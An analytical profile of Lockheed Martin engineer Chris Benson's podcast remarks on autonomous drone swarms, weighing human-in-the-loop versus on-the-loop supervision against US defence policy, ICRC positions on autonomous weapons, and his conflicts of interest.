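Benson has moved from strategy to engineering at Lockheed Martin. In January 2020 he was still calling himself Principal AI Strategist. Whitenack introduced him as a principal AI research engineer at the company in Practical AI's *Agentic AI for Drone & Robotic Swarming*, released on 15 July 2025. That is the earliest known dated use of the new title, so the change came at some point between those dates.

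Changelog's host page still listed him as a strategist in September 2025, probably only because nobody had updated it. The newest episode on the page was from October 2024, shortly before Changelog stopped producing the show. The credits on older episodes don't narrow the date either, because the podcast's website seems to show his current title on all of them.

On Sessionize, Benson writes that he specialises in "massively scaled, fully autonomous, all-domain swarm warfare". "All-domain" means on land, at sea, underwater, in the air and in space. He has explained the general idea of a swarm, mostly with civilian examples, but does not seem to have said publicly which vehicles or programmes he works on.

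### What counts as a swarm

Benson joked in the July 2025 episode that ten people in a room would give about 17 definitions of swarming. His own definition requires many fully autonomous machines to coordinate their movements so closely that they carry out a mission, under human supervision, as a "single independent logical distributed decentralized decisioning entity". He admitted that this sounded military and said that companies could use their own terms, such as "goal" instead of "mission".

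Benson explained the adjectives in his definition using starlings. Thousands of birds turn together, so the flock behaves like a single thing, but no bird is in charge and nobody directs them from outside. Each bird senses its neighbours, avoids hitting them and adjusts, and the flock's direction arises from all of them at once. Benson liked Whitenack's word for this, "emergent", and said he might add it to his definition. The version in the episode notes includes it.

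By this standard, most of what people call swarms are just fleets. In a drone light show, each drone follows its own path, which a person programmed beforehand, and doesn't react to the others. Benson also excluded vehicles that carry out a set plan together, like a football team running a play, even if they exchange some messages. Warehouse robots don't qualify because they can share a reliable Wi-Fi network, which lets a central server make the decisions and direct each robot. A self-driving car doesn't qualify either because, although it makes its own decisions, it makes them only for itself.

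A swarm is useful where machines can't connect reliably to a central server. Benson and Whitenack discussed remote oil and gas sites, the deep sea and disaster areas. Each machine there has to carry its own computer and AI models, usually on battery power. Benson said real swarms were still rare outside the laboratory in mid-2025 because models small enough to run on such hardware were only then becoming good enough. He recommended that curious listeners start with cheap hobby electronics and ROS 2, a free software kit for robots that has some tools for building swarms.

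Benson's main example was disaster rescue. Suppose a hurricane has brought down a building and the local phone masts, and rescuers send in twelve robots. Some fly, some can lift rubble and some are small enough to crawl under it. No single robot can run every model, so three analyse sound for voices while three others search camera images for gaps. Their results disagree about where a survivor might be. The robots then hold what programmers call an election, which automatically picks one machine's answer based on which has the best view and the best radio contact with the rest. They act on the winner's result, so a lifter moves a slab, a crawler goes underneath and a drone hovers where it can relay messages. If the lifter's battery dies, the remaining robots choose again.

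One robot is therefore briefly in charge, which doesn't quite fit the comparison with starlings. But any robot can take over the job, so losing one doesn't stop the search the way losing a central server would.

Benson said he had worked on autonomous robots as early as 2018, the year he left Honeywell, though he didn't say for whom.

### The argument from speed and rivals

Benson made his most direct case for military AI in December 2019, when Software Engineering Daily's host asked how AI had changed modern warfare. He said AI was a set of tools available worldwide and in every industry, so it would have uses in defence too. He mentioned Russia and China as the potential adversaries people usually name. He added that conflict was speeding up, and that AI could help "humans that are the primary drivers of those missions" by giving them new abilities or making existing ones faster.

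This argument is stronger than it may sound because it doesn't depend on anyone liking military AI. No country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself, so a country that refuses to use AI changes only its own forces. If its rivals can then detect and respond to an attack sooner, it may lose people it could have protected, and it may be more likely to be attacked. AI could also improve human judgement, because an officer who doesn't have to sort through hours of sensor data has more time to make a decision. Benson didn't state all of these steps, but they follow naturally from what he said.

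Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, drew much the same conclusion in May 2024 after riding in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that an AI system flew in a mock dogfight against a human pilot. "It's a security risk not to have it," he said, according to Copp's *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* (2024). Four days after that report, Benson and Whitenack discussed the aircraft in Practical AI's *Autonomous fighter jets* (2024). The episode's chapter list includes nearly six minutes on "AI double standards", which suggests they talked about whether people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a pilot's.

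In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling another F-16 in test flights in Florida. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force and DARPA have converted for such tests.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general whom Benson called in 2019 the closest thing to a US director of AI policy, is a more complicated ally. He set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Changelog's *Jack Shanahan*, he came on the podcast on 20 February 2024 to discuss his written testimony to a US Senate forum on AI and national security. He supports bringing AI into the armed forces, but in a later *Scaling Laws* interview (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025), he challenged the popular idea of an AI arms race and stressed public trust.

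Benson's argument gives a reason to develop military AI, but it doesn't establish how fast to develop it or which decisions to hand over to it. A country can take its rivals seriously without treating every delay as a defeat. If leaders believe they are in a race, they will be tempted to skip the tests needed to find out whether a system works.

### In the loop and on the loop

The bigger difficulty is that the argument from speed also supports letting AI act without human approval. If AI is valuable because conflict is too fast for humans, then the person who has to approve its actions will eventually be the slowest part of the system. In 2019 Benson called humans the primary drivers, but by 2025 he was describing machines that mostly decide for themselves while a person watches.

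He addressed this when Whitenack compared swarms to mobs, which do things that no member would do alone. Benson admitted it was easy to lose sight of the issue in his enthusiasm for the technology. He said swarms need guardrails and distinguished two kinds of human control. A person in the loop takes part directly in a decision, for example by saying yes or no. A person on the loop supervises the whole swarm and can reject its decisions, or recall it and shut it down. He thought large swarms would often need the second kind because nobody could follow every machine at every moment.

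So a swarm that Benson calls "fully autonomous" can still have a supervisor. He spoke of the supervisor approving or disapproving the swarm's decision, but didn't specify whether the swarm would wait for approval or go ahead unless someone objected. In the rescue example, if the swarm had to wait, the supervisor would have to agree before the lifter touched a slab. If it didn't, the supervisor would have to notice any danger, such as the slab holding up a staircase, in time to stop the lifter.

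In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise*, the roboticist Julie Adams described work showing that one person can supervise a swarm of more than 100 autonomous ground and aerial robots. The interview was about uses such as fighting wildfires and delivering packages, though, and judging a hundred separate decisions to use force is harder than keeping a hundred robots on task.

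There is also a tension, which Benson didn't discuss, between his reason for building swarms and his way of controlling them. He wants computers on the vehicles because communications may fail, but a supervisor can't veto anything without communications. This doesn't rule out supervision, since a stop signal needs much less bandwidth than steering every vehicle, and designers can have machines pause when they lose contact. But the more often the machines pause, the less useful they are in the places they were meant for.

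He also didn't discuss weapons. The episode was about swarms in general, and none of his examples involved using force. In the interviews discussed here, Benson does not say whether a machine should ever select a human target, or whether a person should approve each attack. His specialism in swarm warfare doesn't show his view on either question, because armed forces also use uncrewed vehicles to scout and carry supplies.

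### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Benson said that in the US military, under "current regulations", people most often talk about humans in the loop. That may describe common practice, but the written rule is looser. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including weapons that a person supervises and can stop. An armed swarm with a human on the loop could therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive. Senior officials would then have to review it before development and again before use, with exceptions mainly for supervised defensive systems.

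The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants firmer limits. In its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it called for new binding rules that would ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the targets and the area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off. This supervision is close to Benson's human on the loop. The ICRC would accept some supervised weapons aimed at objects, but doesn't think supervision makes a weapon that targets people acceptable.

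One disagreement is about whether a person or a machine should select the target. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to spare a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC argues that these judgements depend on context, and that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is wrong even if the software is accurate. Defenders of autonomy reply that frightened, tired people make terrible mistakes too, and that a more accurate machine would save lives. Better technology could resolve the worry about accuracy but not the moral objection.

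Swarms are harder to predict than single machines because their behaviour emerges from many machines reacting to one another and to their surroundings. Benson values swarms for this emergent behaviour. The US directive relies on realistic testing, which can rule out a lot of bad behaviour but can't cover every situation a large swarm might meet. The ICRC would ban a weapon if its behaviour remained too unpredictable. Benson's answer, for swarms in general, was that the supervisor can reject unwanted behaviour. That works for a slow search through rubble, but an attack may be over before the supervisor understands what is happening.

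The US directive places responsibility for mistakes on the people who authorise, direct and operate the weapon. The ICRC also insists that legal duties belong to people and can't be passed to a machine. They differ on how much a person must know and control for that responsibility to be meaningful. If a swarm picks a target through an election among twelve vehicles, the commander who launched it may not have known what it would attack, and the supervisor may have had two seconds to object. A court could hold the commander responsible for launching the swarm, but it would be much harder to show that anyone had chosen the particular target. Benson applied the Pentagon's principles to a car crash in 2020, but he did not discuss blame when he explained swarms.

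### The Beyer interviews

Benson came closest to addressing this dispute in his second interview with Congressman Don Beyer. Their first, on 29 May 2024, mainly covered Beyer's decision to enrol in a computer science degree at 72 and his work on AI in Congress. Beyer had written a bill to require more openness about large AI models.

In Practical AI's *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (14 May 2026), Benson asked about surveillance and the misuse of AI, and Beyer himself brought up autonomous weapons. He said Anthropic was in a dispute with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over them, and that the administration didn't seem to want a human in the loop. He expected that China, India and North Korea could all have weapons that operate without one, and asked who would win if such a weapon met one with a human in it.

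This extends Benson's argument about speed and rivals to a conclusion he had not drawn. Beyer found it troubling and called the moral questions deep. Earlier in the interview, Beyer had suggested a new Geneva Convention on AI with China, Europe and others, since rules that bind only the United States wouldn't work for long. Such a treaty would weaken the argument about rivals if countries could verify each other's compliance. That would be difficult, because a software update might be enough to let a weapon operate without a human.

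Benson didn't answer the question about who would win and instead discussed the contract between Anthropic and the government. According to the podcast's transcript, he said that every company sets terms for how customers may use its products, and that a government that dislikes the terms can choose another supplier. To him it looked like "a normal business process that went off the wheels", and he asked whether the administration's reaction was a matter of ego.

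He was defending a supplier's right to set limits, not necessarily the limits themselves. By the same reasoning, a company willing to sell AI for fully autonomous weapons would also be within its rights. Beyer pointed out that the department had quickly turned to OpenAI instead, so one company's terms may change who supplies the software but not how the military uses it.

### Speaking as a defence contractor's employee

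At the start of the swarming episode, Benson said that he was giving only his personal views, not those of his employer, Lockheed Martin. Changelog's host page has a similar line. He still has a financial interest in the subject, since he earns his living from military autonomy and the company could profit if armed forces buy more of it.

The F-16 episode is the clearest case, because Benson was discussing a project in which his own employer took part. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists Skunk Works, the company's advanced projects division, among the industry partners in the programme behind the X-62A's AI flights. The episode's published summary doesn't mention the company's involvement. There is no evidence that Benson worked on the project himself.

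Benson left Lockheed Martin out of his introduction to the second Beyer interview, but he did not regularly do so. Whitenack named the company when he introduced the swarming episode, and Benson named it at the start of the 2026 interview with Ben Buchanan, two months before he spoke to Beyer.

Money may not be the strongest influence on him anyway. In 2019 he called the work at Lockheed Martin "so freaking cool" that he would turn down two million dollars to leave and start his own company. An engineer that enthusiastic will tend to see a technology's promise first, as Benson more or less admitted when Whitenack brought up the mob. He can also be critical when it might be awkward for his employer. In the Beyer interview he sided with Anthropic against the leadership of the Department of Defense, Lockheed Martin's main customer.

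His silence on the use of force is harder to interpret, because he has said there are limits on what he can discuss about his ethics work. He may have firm views on autonomous weapons that he isn't free to share.
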